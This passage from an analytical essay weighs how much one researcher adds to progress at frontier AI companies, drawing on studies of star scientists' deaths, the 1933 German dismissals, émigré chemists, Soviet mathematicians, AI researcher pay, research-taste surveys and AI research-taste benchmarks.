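The 5.2 percent rise is in papers by other scientists. The researchers removed the star's own papers from every count, before and after the death, so that the end of the star's output would not show up as a decline in the field. The rise therefore does not show that a field loses nothing when a star dies.

Whether the subfield ended up with more papers in total depends on what share the star had written. If the star had written 5 percent, a 5.2 percent increase in the remaining 95 percent would just about replace them. If the star had written 10 percent, the subfield would still be about 5 percent short. Counting papers also gives a star's paper the same weight as anyone else's. The gain in highly cited work is a point in the outsiders' favour, but nobody has compared it with the highly cited papers the star would have gone on to write.

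Azoulay and colleagues found that the outsiders wrote more in the dead star's subfields but less in others, so their total output did not rise. The star had stopped publishing and, judging by the earlier study, the star's collaborators were producing less. A subfield of 76 papers can therefore recover completely while science as a whole produces less than it would have if the star had lived.

How much a researcher would speed up AI therefore depends on where the people who would otherwise fill the gap come from. If they leave other work on AI capabilities, the researcher's absence still slows the field, but the delay shifts to the work they left. If they come from biology or finance, AI may lose very little.

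A death late in a career shows what the scientist's remaining years would have added, but not how the field would have developed if the scientist had never joined it. By 57 or 61, most of these people had already published the work that made them stars, and their colleagues could go on using it. Azoulay and his coauthors make the same point, adding that a star's effect over a whole career is likely to be positive even if a subfield does better without them at the end. The deaths therefore probably understate what a field would lose if a future star never entered it. On the other hand, a death suddenly ends working relationships, which does not happen when someone declines a job.

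### Whether a star can hold a field back

If outsiders enter a field only after its star dies, something must have kept them away before. Few of the stars had the means to block rivals, though. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel and another three edited journals.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own field. Outsiders published 13 percent more papers after the death of a star with above-median citations, and 4 percent more after the death of one below the median. When the stars are split by research funding instead, the increases are 18 percent for the better-funded stars and 1 percent for the others.

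The surviving collaborators may also have kept some outsiders away. After the more eminent stars died, outsiders' papers rose by 14 percent if none of the star's coauthors had recently sat on a grant panel, and did not rise if any had. Outsiders also seemed slower to enter subfields where researchers used similar methods or wrote papers together. These comparisons are only correlations, since stars were not randomly assigned influential coauthors, and several of the differences could be noise.

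The subfields that grew most after a star's death were ones where the star's work had been losing momentum, which fits the idea of a leader past their best. But most of the overall effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the deaths of older ones changed little. This is hard to reconcile with Planck's picture of older scientists holding back younger ones.

The evidence supports the claim that an eminent scientist can delay new approaches in a narrow area. It does not show that the average star slows science down, because the newcomers were already doing useful work elsewhere. Azoulay and his coauthors also note that keeping outsiders away may help a young field, whose members need to agree on methods before they can build on each other's results.

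These findings offer little reassurance to someone worried about joining a capabilities team. They can't expect their presence to discourage others from working on the same problem unless they are well known. A well-known researcher might have that effect, but on these figures it would be small compared with the work they did themselves.

### Inventors and their employers

University scientists choose their own problems and publish what they find. Inventors who work for companies are more like the staff of an AI company, and the data on them are good because patents list everyone who contributed.

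Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, combined American patent and tax records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor born in the same year who had filed the same number of patent applications, and gave the living inventor a made-up date of death. Then they compared the two inventors' co-inventors. Eight years after a real death, the dead inventor's co-inventors were earning 4 percent less than the living inventor's, and their patents, weighted by citations, had fallen by 15 percent.

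The inventors who died had filed an average of 2.5 patent applications each, close to the average for all inventors. So the death of an ordinary inventor can greatly reduce the output of their closest collaborators, and in percentage terms this drop was larger than the one that followed the deaths of star scientists.

Each dead inventor had only about three co-inventors in the sample, though, compared with 47 coauthors for each star. Three people losing 15 percent comes to a bit less than half of one person's output, while 47 people losing 8 percent of all their work comes to almost four people's output. Life science papers and patents are too different for the ratio between these totals to mean much, but the comparison suggests that the stars' effect on others was large mainly because they had so many collaborators.

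Jaravel et al. attribute most of the loss to what they call *team-specific capital*, the skills and habits that make two people productive together but are useless with anyone else. Close partners lost the most, and much of the fall consisted of patents they would have filed with the dead inventor. The researchers ruled out general disruption at the employer as the main cause by looking at colleagues who had never shared a patent with that person.

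They also found that this capital builds up over several joint projects and does not depend on two people being a natural match from the start. A new recruit therefore starts with none. The recruit would build it over time, but so would anyone else who took the job, so most of this loss is not part of the counterfactual effect of accepting an offer.

*Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence closer to what happens inside a company. It examined 845 unexpected deaths of German inventors aged 60 or younger. Their former collaborators filed about 2 percent fewer patents on average over the next five years. Collaborators who worked for a different employer filed about 5 percent fewer, while those who worked for the same employer as the dead inventor showed no decline.

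Poege and coauthors think the employer makes the difference. A company that loses an inventor wants to keep the project going, and it can most easily turn to colleagues who already know the work. That gives those colleagues bargaining power, which they can use to get more resources or better conditions. In the two years after a death, they were more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. These changes came before any difference in patenting, so they weren't simply a reward for filing more patents.

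This is the best evidence here that a company can absorb the loss of one researcher, but it covers only the survivors' patents. The dead inventor's patents stopped, and Poege et al. did not measure whether the company as a whole produced as much as before. If the company gave the survivors extra money or staff, other projects may have received less. The estimate for colleagues at the same employer is also too imprecise to rule out a fall of 2 or 3 percent.

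### Large teams and costly equipment

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that organise research differently. Most life scientists work in small or medium-sized laboratories, spread over many nearly independent subfields. But in particle physics, the equipment is so expensive that a handful of huge teams do most of the work. Where research depends on such equipment, Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over after a star's death, because insiders control access to it. They also leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research, where market signals influence which approaches people pursue.

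They could check the point about equipment only roughly. About a tenth of their subfields relied heavily on clinical trials, which need large organisations. The effect in those subfields was about the same size as elsewhere, but the estimate was too imprecise to settle the question.

Frontier AI companies have the features this warning is about, since their teams are large, their experiments need enormous computing power, and they keep many of their methods secret. A biologist with a grant could start working on yeast spores the year after Herskowitz died, but a university researcher would have to be hired by a frontier company to take over the work of someone who left a gap there. Outsiders could make up for the loss, as they did in biology, only by being recruited or by working at a rival company.

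If colleagues fill the gap instead of outsiders, they are likely to share the researcher's approach, and the field may not get the kind of new ideas that outsiders brought to biology. A leading researcher's choice of direction, good or bad, could then persist longer after they are gone than it would in a university field.

Expensive equipment can also make a single person matter less. When a researcher leaves, the company can give their chips to another team the same day. If computing power limits progress more than people do, the next-best experiment will use most of the computing power the missing researcher would have used, and the loss is only the difference in value between the two experiments. That difference may be small for a typical employee and large for someone unusually good at choosing which experiments to run.

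## What happens when scientists are expelled or move

When a scientist dies, everyone loses their future work. A scientist who moves from Göttingen to New York keeps working, so New York gains some or all of what Göttingen loses, and the world's total output may barely change. Studies of moves compare places or fields that lost or gained someone with others that did not. They can show how much a person matters to a department or a country, but they are much weaker evidence of how much that person adds to science as a whole. Both questions matter for a job offer from a frontier AI company, because some candidates already work for a rival and others would be new to frontier work.

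### The dismissals of 1933

In April 1933, two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, to which most German professors belonged. It applied even to people with only one Jewish grandparent. By the end of 1934 the universities had dismissed roughly 1,100 academics, about 15 percent of the total. Most of them emigrated, and the majority found university posts abroad.

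The economist Fabian Waldinger has used these dismissals as a natural experiment in several papers. Some departments lost more than half their staff while others lost nobody. Göttingen lost 10 of its 16 mathematicians. Heidelberg lost three of its five mathematicians but none of its physicists.

The dismissed scientists were often the best in their fields. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2012) reports that they made up 15 percent of physicists but had received 64 percent of the citations to physicists' papers from the previous five years, about ten times as many per head as the physicists who stayed. Dismissed chemists had slightly less than twice as many per head as the chemists who stayed.

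### Students, colleagues and coauthors

Students' careers suffered when professors were expelled. *Quality matters* (Waldinger 2010) covers everyone who took a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938, and measures each department's quality by its professors' citations. A one-standard-deviation fall in quality made a student 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points less likely to become a full professor. It also reduced their lifetime citations by 6.3, compared with an average of about 11 per student.

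Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Professors who stayed behind after losing colleagues in their own department published as much as before, even when those colleagues had been exceptionally good.

An earlier draft, *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009), also looks at coauthors, many of whom worked at different universities. Losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. The effect came entirely from pairs who had written together in the previous four years. Azoulay and colleagues found no significant difference between recent and earlier coauthors of stars who died.

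Scientists in the 1930s seem to have produced a good deal more when they coauthored papers with a brilliant physicist, but little more when they only worked down the corridor from one. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) suggest in *How stars matter* that colleagues may matter more today because teams have become much more important in science. People on the same team at an AI company share code and experiments, which makes them more like the coauthors Waldinger studied than like professors in the same building.

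### People compared with buildings

In the published version of *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of German cities. Bombers aimed so poorly that damage to particular university buildings was close to random. The data cover 105 science departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980.

When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, which on average meant one person, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, measured against the spread between departments in the same subject. When a department lost 10 percent of its buildings, output fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Bombed departments had caught up by 1961, but departments that lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost fifty years after the losses.

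This comparison understates the importance of buildings, because a physics department that lost its laboratory could use the chemists' rooms but couldn't have a chemist do theoretical physics. In Waldinger's 2012 draft, output falls by 0.11 when damage is measured across all of a university's science buildings, or by 0.13 after correcting for errors in the destruction records. Losing people still reduced output more, but the initial effect was less than twice as large. Bombed departments also recovered because governments paid to rebuild them.

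Waldinger adds that fields which depend on very expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators, might take much longer to recover from losing it. The same could be true of frontier AI.

In the long run, the dismissal of one scientist of any quality reduced a department's citation-weighted output by between 0.18 and 0.32 standard deviations. The dismissal of a scientist in the top 5 percent reduced it by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, or four to five times as much.

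### Why the loss of a star lasted

The departments' output fell partly because they shrank. But by 1980 they were back to full size, and their output had still not recovered. Waldinger finds that whom they hired mattered more than their size.

Good scientists attract other good scientists. The mathematician David Hilbert helped bring the physicist Max Born to Göttingen, and Born used his influence to bring in another physicist, James Franck. Born and Franck both won Nobel Prizes, and both lost their posts in 1933. After that, Göttingen had nobody of their standing to attract similar physicists. Across all departments, each dismissal reduced the average quality of later recruits by 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations, and a star's dismissal reduced it by considerably more. Universities also tended to hire their own former students, so a department that trained weaker students after 1933 went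 on to employ some of them.

Waldinger estimates that by 1980 the affected departments had published 9,576 fewer papers in top journals because of the dismissals, a loss of about a third of their output. That is roughly eight times the 1,181 papers the dismissed scientists wrote themselves.

The figure of 9,576 papers comes from comparing departments, so it does not measure the loss to science, or even to Germany. Suppose a talented young physicist in 1950 would have gone to Göttingen if Born had still been there, but went to Heidelberg instead. Heidelberg physics is one of the departments that Waldinger uses for comparison, so this choice widens the measured gap both by lowering Göttingen's output and by raising Heidelberg's, although German physics has lost nobody. The estimate does not separate recruits like this from people who left Germany or gave up science.

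Another reason for caution is that quantitative research cited in a footnote in the 2009 draft found that the dismissals contributed only mildly to the shift of scientific leadership from Germany to the United States.

### What a department gains by hiring a star

Agrawal and colleagues studied what happens when a department hires a star scientist. They compared evolutionary biology departments that hired one with those that did not, using a sample of 140 departments that published almost 150,000 articles between 1980 and 2008. Output per scientist rose by 46 percent after the star arrived.

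Hardly any of this improvement came from the scientists who were already there. Those who worked on subjects close to the star's did better, but those who worked on other subjects did relatively worse, perhaps because money that might have gone to them went to the star's area. The two effects cancelled out. The department improved mainly because the scientists who joined after the star were 64 percent better, on average, than earlier recruits. The effect on recruitment was strongest outside the top-ranked departments.

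These figures are less reliable than Waldinger's because the stars chose to move. A department that has just received a large donation may hire a star and several other good people, and would have improved even without the star. Agrawal and colleagues ran three further tests that supported a causal interpretation, but they still recommend caution.

Even if the star did cause the improvement, each of those recruits was one that another department didn't get. Agrawal and colleagues think their results fit a fixed total shared among departments better than a growing total. A dean who wants a stronger department therefore has reason to hire the star, but a government that wants more evolutionary biology has little reason to care which department the star chooses.

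### Chemists who brought others into their fields

Scientists who arrive from abroad are a better test of whether a field's total output can grow, because they add to the people a country already has. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) traced 535 chemists who taught at German and Austrian universities in the early 1930s. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, 26 of whom later worked in the United States.

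The researchers identified the chemists' fields from their patents, using the US Patent Office's categories. Émigrés had patented in 60 categories. The comparison group was a further 106 categories in which other German chemists, but no émigrés, had patented. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields relative to the comparison fields. The increase lasted into the 1950s, according to *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

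The émigrés may have chosen fields that were about to grow in America anyway, so Moser and colleagues repeated the analysis using the pre-1933 fields of all the dismissed chemists, who could not have been planning for the American market at that time. The estimate rose to 71 percent, possibly because antisemitism kept émigrés out of some of the most promising fields. The chemical company DuPont, for example, rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, for looking too Jewish. But the estimates shrank noticeably when the researchers allowed for trends in each field that had begun before the émigrés came.

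American inventors who already worked in these fields did not become more productive. The growth came from people new to them, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 categories. After the deaths of star biologists, by contrast, the outsiders who entered their fields wrote less in other fields.

Dividing the 31 percent rise among the 26 professors doesn't give the effect of one chemist, because many less senior German chemists also fled to America and worked in the same fields. Moser and colleagues treat the professors as a guide to where this larger group went. The data contain about 1.4 million patents over 51 years, so if the professors' categories were of average size, the rise would come to very roughly 2,000 patents a year. That is almost 80 a year for each professor, while the professors' own patents together rarely exceeded ten a year.

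### Mathematicians who took other people's places

For most of the twentieth century, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with the West, and the two sides specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about a thousand of them emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared Americans who had worked on the newcomers' subjects with those who had not.

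From 1992 to 2008 the newcomers published an average of 20 more papers each than the Americans. They also brought ideas that Americans lacked. A Soviet visitor helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem he had been stuck on for 20 years, after he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer.

But American mathematicians in the same fields as the Soviet émigrés published less. The study's best-known figure, a drop of about a third, is for an American whose interests matched the Soviets' completely, compared with one whose interests were unrelated. Few people were close to a complete match. The quarter of Americans whose interests overlapped most with the Soviets' also wrote nearly a fifth fewer papers that ranked among the most cited 10 percent. Young mathematicians at universities that hired an émigré were more likely to leave, usually for a weaker university.

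The total number of papers was almost unchanged. Based on their earlier record, the Americans should have published about 9,480 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. They published 8,875 and the émigrés published 371, for a total of 9,246, which is slightly below the forecast. A second method that runs to 2008 puts the total slightly above the forecast. Neither difference is statistically significant. The émigrés' own students did well, but students of Americans in the affected fields did worse, and Borjas and Doran calculate that the net effect on students was probably negative.

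This was apparently because America had almost no new posts to offer. The number of mathematicians at universities that award doctorates rose only from 6,008 to 6,147 in the first half of the 1990s, and at the leading departments it fell. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department wrote to 54 foundations asking for money to employ Soviet mathematicians, and all refused.

### When newcomers add to the total

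A newcomer adds all their work to the total only if they fill a new post, because taking an existing one displaces someone else's work. In the Soviet case, many of the displaced mathematicians stopped publishing, so they added little elsewhere.

Chemistry had more room for newcomers than mathematics did. A company that expects to profit from a new material can open a laboratory, and the Patent Office doesn't limit how many patents it grants, whereas journals have limited pages. Moser and colleagues suggest that competition for journal space and other fixed resources might explain the losses among American mathematicians.

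Part of the contrast, though, comes from whom the studies count. Borjas and Doran's totals cover the émigrés and Americans who were already publishing before 1990. Moser and colleagues include people who entered the field later, and they found no gain among established inventors either. If the Soviet mathematicians drew new people into their subjects from the mid-1990s on, Borjas and Doran's totals would miss them. But a large wave of newcomers seems unlikely, since so few posts were available.

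Frontier AI partly resembles both cases. A company with plenty of money can create a job for anyone good enough, as a chemical company could. But it can't add computing power as quickly, so a newcomer's experiments may displace someone else's. A new hire who finds ways to get more out of the same chips adds more than one who only runs more experiments.

### From university to company

The results from German departments that lost professors in 1933 suggest what to expect when an AI professor leaves a university for a company. Other professors' work would change little. Recent coauthors would publish less unless the collaboration continued, and students would lose the most. If the professor was a star, the department would also find it harder to recruit good people for years.

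Comparing a professor's move to an AI company with the expulsions from Göttingen exaggerates the damage. Göttingen lost most of its mathematics department almost at once, and those who emigrated could hardly keep supervising their students from abroad. A professor who joins an AI company can see current students through their doctorates, keep a part-time university post or bring students to the company.

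A professor who moves to an AI company gains far more computing power and can see their ideas used in the strongest models. At the university, they would have published their results for every company to use and trained people whom those companies would later hire. The move probably speeds up the company's work now and may slow the field a little in later years, when their students would have started work. The same applies to a new PhD who chooses a company over an academic career, though they might never have trained any students.

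### Shifting the lead and adding to the total

Suppose that company A will reach some dangerous level of AI 12 weeks before company B, and that one researcher's work brings forward the date of whichever company employs them by a week. Assume for now that nobody replaces anybody and that no ideas pass between the companies. The researcher's choices then have these effects:

| Move | Combined progress of A and B | Date the first company gets there | A's lead |
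|---|---|---|---|
| From A to B | No change | 1 week later | 10 weeks |
| From B to A | No change | 1 week earlier | 14 weeks |
| From outside to A | 1 week more | 1 week earlier | 13 weeks |
| From outside to B | 1 week more | No change | 11 weeks |

A researcher who moves between the two companies shifts the lead by two weeks but adds nothing to the total, while one who joins from outside shifts the lead by one week and adds to the total. The second and third rows matter most to someone who mainly fears that powerful AI will come too soon, and the last column matters to someone who cares which company is in front, as Carlsmith does. A smaller lead could also make both companies hurry and bring the dates forward, an effect the table doesn't include.

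Real moves are more complicated because companies fill vacancies. If a researcher moves from company A to company B and A hires an equally good replacement from a university, the result is the same as if the replacement had joined B directly. The move has added a researcher to the industry, even though the person who moved was already in it. Similarly, if an outsider takes a job at A that an employee of B would otherwise have filled, the outsider adds nothing at A, but B keeps its employee.

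When a researcher moves from employer A to employer B, they take some of their knowledge to B, while A keeps the methods they learned there. If B would have needed months to work out the same things, the move speeds up B by more than it slows A. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled, even though translations of many Soviet journals had been on sale for decades. An AI researcher who changes employers may likewise bring unpublished ideas.

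A star could add to either effect by attracting other researchers, whereas an unknown recruit would attract few. If a well-known researcher joins A and people follow them from B, the lead shifts further. If people follow them from physics, finance or AI safety work, the frontier gains several researchers because of one person's decision, and counting only that person's own work would miss most of the decision's effect.

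## What is known about researchers inside frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies keep much of their work secret, so counting papers reveals little about their researchers. The evidence comes instead from what the companies pay them, surveys and interviews with a small number of people, and tests of how well AI does the same work.

### Pay and the superstar effect

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough figures for annual pay: about $50,000 for a postdoc (a researcher in a temporary university post), roughly $1 million for most researchers at frontier companies, and more than $30 million for the stars. The stars therefore earn about 30 times as much as their colleagues and 600 times as much as a postdoc. The figures for stars come from news reports, and those for their colleagues from a website that collects salary data.

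The economist Sherwin Rosen explained how a small difference in ability can produce a huge difference in pay, so pay may exaggerate how much AI researchers differ in productivity. If the two were proportional, productivity would have a far heavier tail in AI research than in physics, where the 99th percentile has 7.5 times the median's citations. Rosen's *superstar effect* requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that a larger quantity of slightly worse work isn't a good substitute for it. A plumber can only fix one sink at a time, so the best plumber can't serve the whole country. But millions of people can stream the same song, and two fairly good singers don't replace a great one. American wages fit this pattern. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is 1.4.

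AI research seems to meet both conditions. About a billion people use ChatGPT, which runs on a handful of models, so an improvement to one of them reaches a vast market. And a company has only enough computing power for a limited number of experiments, so it can't make up for choosing them poorly by hiring more researchers.

Epoch AI gives the example of a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar researcher gets insights from three of the ten, and a "merely very good" one gets them from two. Hiring a second very good researcher doesn't help much, because both would get the same two insights. Giving them five experiments each wouldn't help either, since at the same success rate each would get one insight.

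The pay gap between researchers depends on how much each insight is worth as well as on how productive the researchers are. Suppose that a very good researcher produces two insights and costs $1 million, that a superstar produces three, and that each insight is worth $30 million to the company. The company gains 2 × 30 − 1 = $59 million from the very good researcher. It would gain just as much from a superstar who costs $31 million, because 3 × 30 − 31 is also 59. The superstar can therefore earn 31 times as much while being only 1.5 times as productive. If each insight were worth $3 million, the superstar could earn at most four times as much.

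The example also shows that a researcher's productivity differs from their counterfactual effect. The company loses one of its three insights if the superstar turns down the job and a very good researcher takes it, but loses nothing if one of several very good researchers turns it down. Pay may be a better guide to counterfactual effect than skill, because it reflects what an employer expects to lose by hiring the next candidate instead.

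A loss to an employer is not always a loss to AI progress, though. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and a company may pay for that knowledge even though the field already has it. A company in a race may also pay a lot for a small lead. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade a fraction of a second sooner, with almost no benefit to society. Many highly paid researchers also manage teams, which is valuable but different from having better ideas. And employers may misjudge how much quality matters.

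High pay is good evidence that companies believe their best researchers are hard to replace, but it is a poor measure of how many times more productive those researchers are.

### Why a star's move proves little

Meta has reportedly offered packages worth $100 million to attract top researchers from OpenAI. If some accept, an improvement in Meta's models and a decline in OpenAI's would not necessarily show how important those researchers were.

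But a company that spends this much on people is probably also buying more chips and reorganising its teams, and any of these could improve its models. OpenAI can also promote someone or hire a replacement. Waldinger could compare 105 science departments, many of which lost nobody in 1933. The few frontier companies all compete for the same people, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

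### Research taste

The superstar in Epoch AI's example is better at judging which experiments are worth running, a skill that people in the field call *research taste*. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts how AI will automate its own development, uses the term for setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The model multiplies taste by the amount of experimental work a company does, so a company whose taste doubles gets twice the research effort from the same chips and coders.

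The model assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times as much as the median researcher. Each standard deviation then multiplies taste by about 1.5, and the mean is only about 9 percent above the median. A researcher at the 99th percentile has 2.7 times the median. The ratio is similar, at 2.9, for *Q*, the lasting quality that Sinatra and colleagues estimated for physicists.

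Nobody has measured the research taste of a frontier company's staff, and the AI Futures Project says that many of the numbers in its model are intuitive guesses. It got answers from twelve people about how far top researchers are ahead of others, but these are only impressions, and one of the model's developers advised taking them "with a huge grain of salt". The answers fit a lognormal curve well, meaning that each standard deviation multiplies taste by about the same factor. The rise per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top was 1.01 times that between the median and the top if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 times if they had 100 in mind. A power law would have given a steeper rise near the top.

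A more serious problem is that the model calculates a company's taste by averaging over its researchers. If three of a company's 1,000 researchers have a taste of 3.7 and the rest have a taste of 1, the average is 1.008, so the three raise it by less than 1 percent. A critic of the model objected that the best people matter more than this because they set the direction for others. If the three direct half of the company's experiments, the company's effective taste is 0.5 × 3.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.35, more than double what it would be without them.

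The developer agreed that a different way of combining people's taste would be better but said the team had run out of time to add one. A realistic version would have to track how much computing power each person controls. Until someone builds it, the figure of 3.7 describes how good a star's judgment is but is of little use for estimating how much of the company's work follows it.

An earlier survey avoided the averaging by asking about whole companies. For *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario called AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how many times faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there than if everyone were as good as the median person. The median answer was 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the answers. Choosing better experiments accounted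 for a factor of 3.25, which leaves about 1.9 for everything else, such as writing the code.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that today's companies are halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between having only median researchers and having only researchers as good as the best. Making everyone as good as the best would then speed up research by √6.25, or 2.5 times. Replacing everyone with a median researcher would slow it by the same factor, a 60 percent cut. That is a much larger loss than the average of individual taste suggests, partly because the survey covers coding and other skills as well as taste. The respondents may also have been thinking of leaders whose decisions affect everyone.

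The halfway point is a guess, and the survey had only eight respondents, who knew the researchers conducting it. Dividing the 6.25 by the number of employees also doesn't give the effect of one person. A company may gain a lot from its first few excellent researchers and much less from the next hundred, because they would all be competing to choose the same experiments.

### What holds research up

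Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company with 30 digital copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. The company would have 900 times as much labour, but the five thought AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power.

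The five people interviewed in March 2024 were contacts of the interviewers. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect AI to advance fairly quickly.

They disagreed about how much a company could gain by choosing its experiments better. One thought that many people already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Another thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, so someone who picks even slightly more of the best ones could make a large difference. A third guessed that most progress comes from exceptional experiments, but that companies already run these, even if they organise everything else badly.

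Small experiments take more coding time than computing time. One interviewee said that *fine-tuning*, which adapts an existing model through further training, is limited more by talent than by computing power. An ordinary engineer may therefore add more to a fine-tuning team than to one that tests changes to the largest models. But small experiments can't replace all the large ones, because some methods work only at scale.

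Researchers still matter when computing power is scarce. Kokotajlo and Lifland report an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median guess was that they would work 60 percent as fast with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess 40 percent for frontier researchers, who depend more on computing power. If computing power were the only constraint, researchers would work 10 percent as fast.

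Extra researchers may also add less because they are looking for the same ideas. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, can reach only those below a certain height. The share of apples left on the tree is

λ*e*^(−*H* − *A*) + (1 − λ)*e*^(−*H*),

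where λ is the share that agents can reach. *H* is the amount spent on human work multiplied by the rate at which people find apples, and *A* is the same for agents.

Without agents, the formula reduces to *e*^(−*H*). Suppose one person working for a year finds 1 percent of the remaining apples. After 100 person-years of work, 37 percent of the apples remain, so the next person finds 37 percent as many as the first did. After 200 person-years, the next person finds 13 percent as many as the first.

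Whether this means one more researcher would add little depends on how progress is measured. Each person still removes 1 percent of the apples that remain. If those apples stand for the cost of training a model to a given standard, every researcher cuts that cost by the same percentage, whether they come first or last. Cunningham and Shetty likewise describe human effort as having a constant proportional return. In the model, people also search independently. Researchers who divide up the tree, or who think differently from one another, would overlap less.

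Agents face a harder limit because they find the easy improvements quickly and cheaply, then almost nothing more, however long they run. Cunningham and Shetty judged that, as of March 2026, an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional could in a week to a month, but that running a second agent would not double the gain.

A public contest gives some idea of how uneven the improvements are. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026 they set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4, an average of about 4 percent per record. Muon, a training method that came from original research during the contest, cut the time by 21 percent, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two improvements made with AI systems cut the time by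 about 1 percent each.

Yet some of the biggest gains took little originality. One contestant gained 32 percent by combining known techniques, and another gained 30 percent by importing an existing tool. Other contestants could have done the same, perhaps within weeks, so the size of these improvements overstates the counterfactual effect of the people who made them. It is harder to say how long it would have taken someone else to develop something like Muon.

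### Speed and value

By 2026, most of these researchers were working with AI agents. Between February and April of that year, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the median was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

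The answers differ because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little to the project if nobody needed the display. The value of the work is a better guide than its speed to how much someone speeds up AI progress.

Even these figures may be too high. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew of METR's earlier study, in which people overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed to produce at least ten times as much value. Two of them had public work it could examine, and it concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

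Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI made them 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and expected that to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. If AI doubled every researcher's value, the ratio between the best researcher and the median one would stay the same, but the absolute difference would double. METR's results don't show whether the best researchers gain more than everyone else.

### Whether agents help or replace the best researchers

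Epoch AI expects the best researchers to pull further ahead, because people with deep intuition and management experience should benefit most as research becomes more like managing a large group of AI agents. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer similarly expects the rewards for original ideas to keep rising across science, because AI has sped up data analysis and writing much more than the choice of what to study.

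Suppose that in Epoch AI's example, agents let the company run 100 experiments instead of ten. The superstar would then get 30 insights and the very good researcher would get 20. The superstar is still only 1.5 times as productive, but choosing the very good researcher would now give the company ten fewer insights, rather than one fewer.

The opposite prediction is that AI will develop its own research taste. If an AI system chose experiments as well as the superstar does, the very good researcher could follow its advice and get 30 insights too. The AI Futures Project expects AI to eventually match the top human researcher, which would make all human researchers obsolete. In the project's model, AI systems replace the weakest researchers first and the strongest last, so for a while the researchers whose judgment still counts would be fewer and more skilled.

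Recent tests of different parts of research taste have had very different results, with AI doing best at designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. The models and experts chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent carried them out so that coding skill would not affect the result. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power to match the best expert attempt on each problem. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs.

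The advantage in computing power was 2.3 times, although the data are compatible with anything from 1.15 to 4.4 times. By this measure, the ability of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores have not shown the same acceleration. The test gives everyone a fixed problem, so it doesn't measure skill at finding good problems.

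AI is worse at judging which projects are worthwhile. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models could identify which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Ten researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and had a clear preference. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the other models did no better than guessing.

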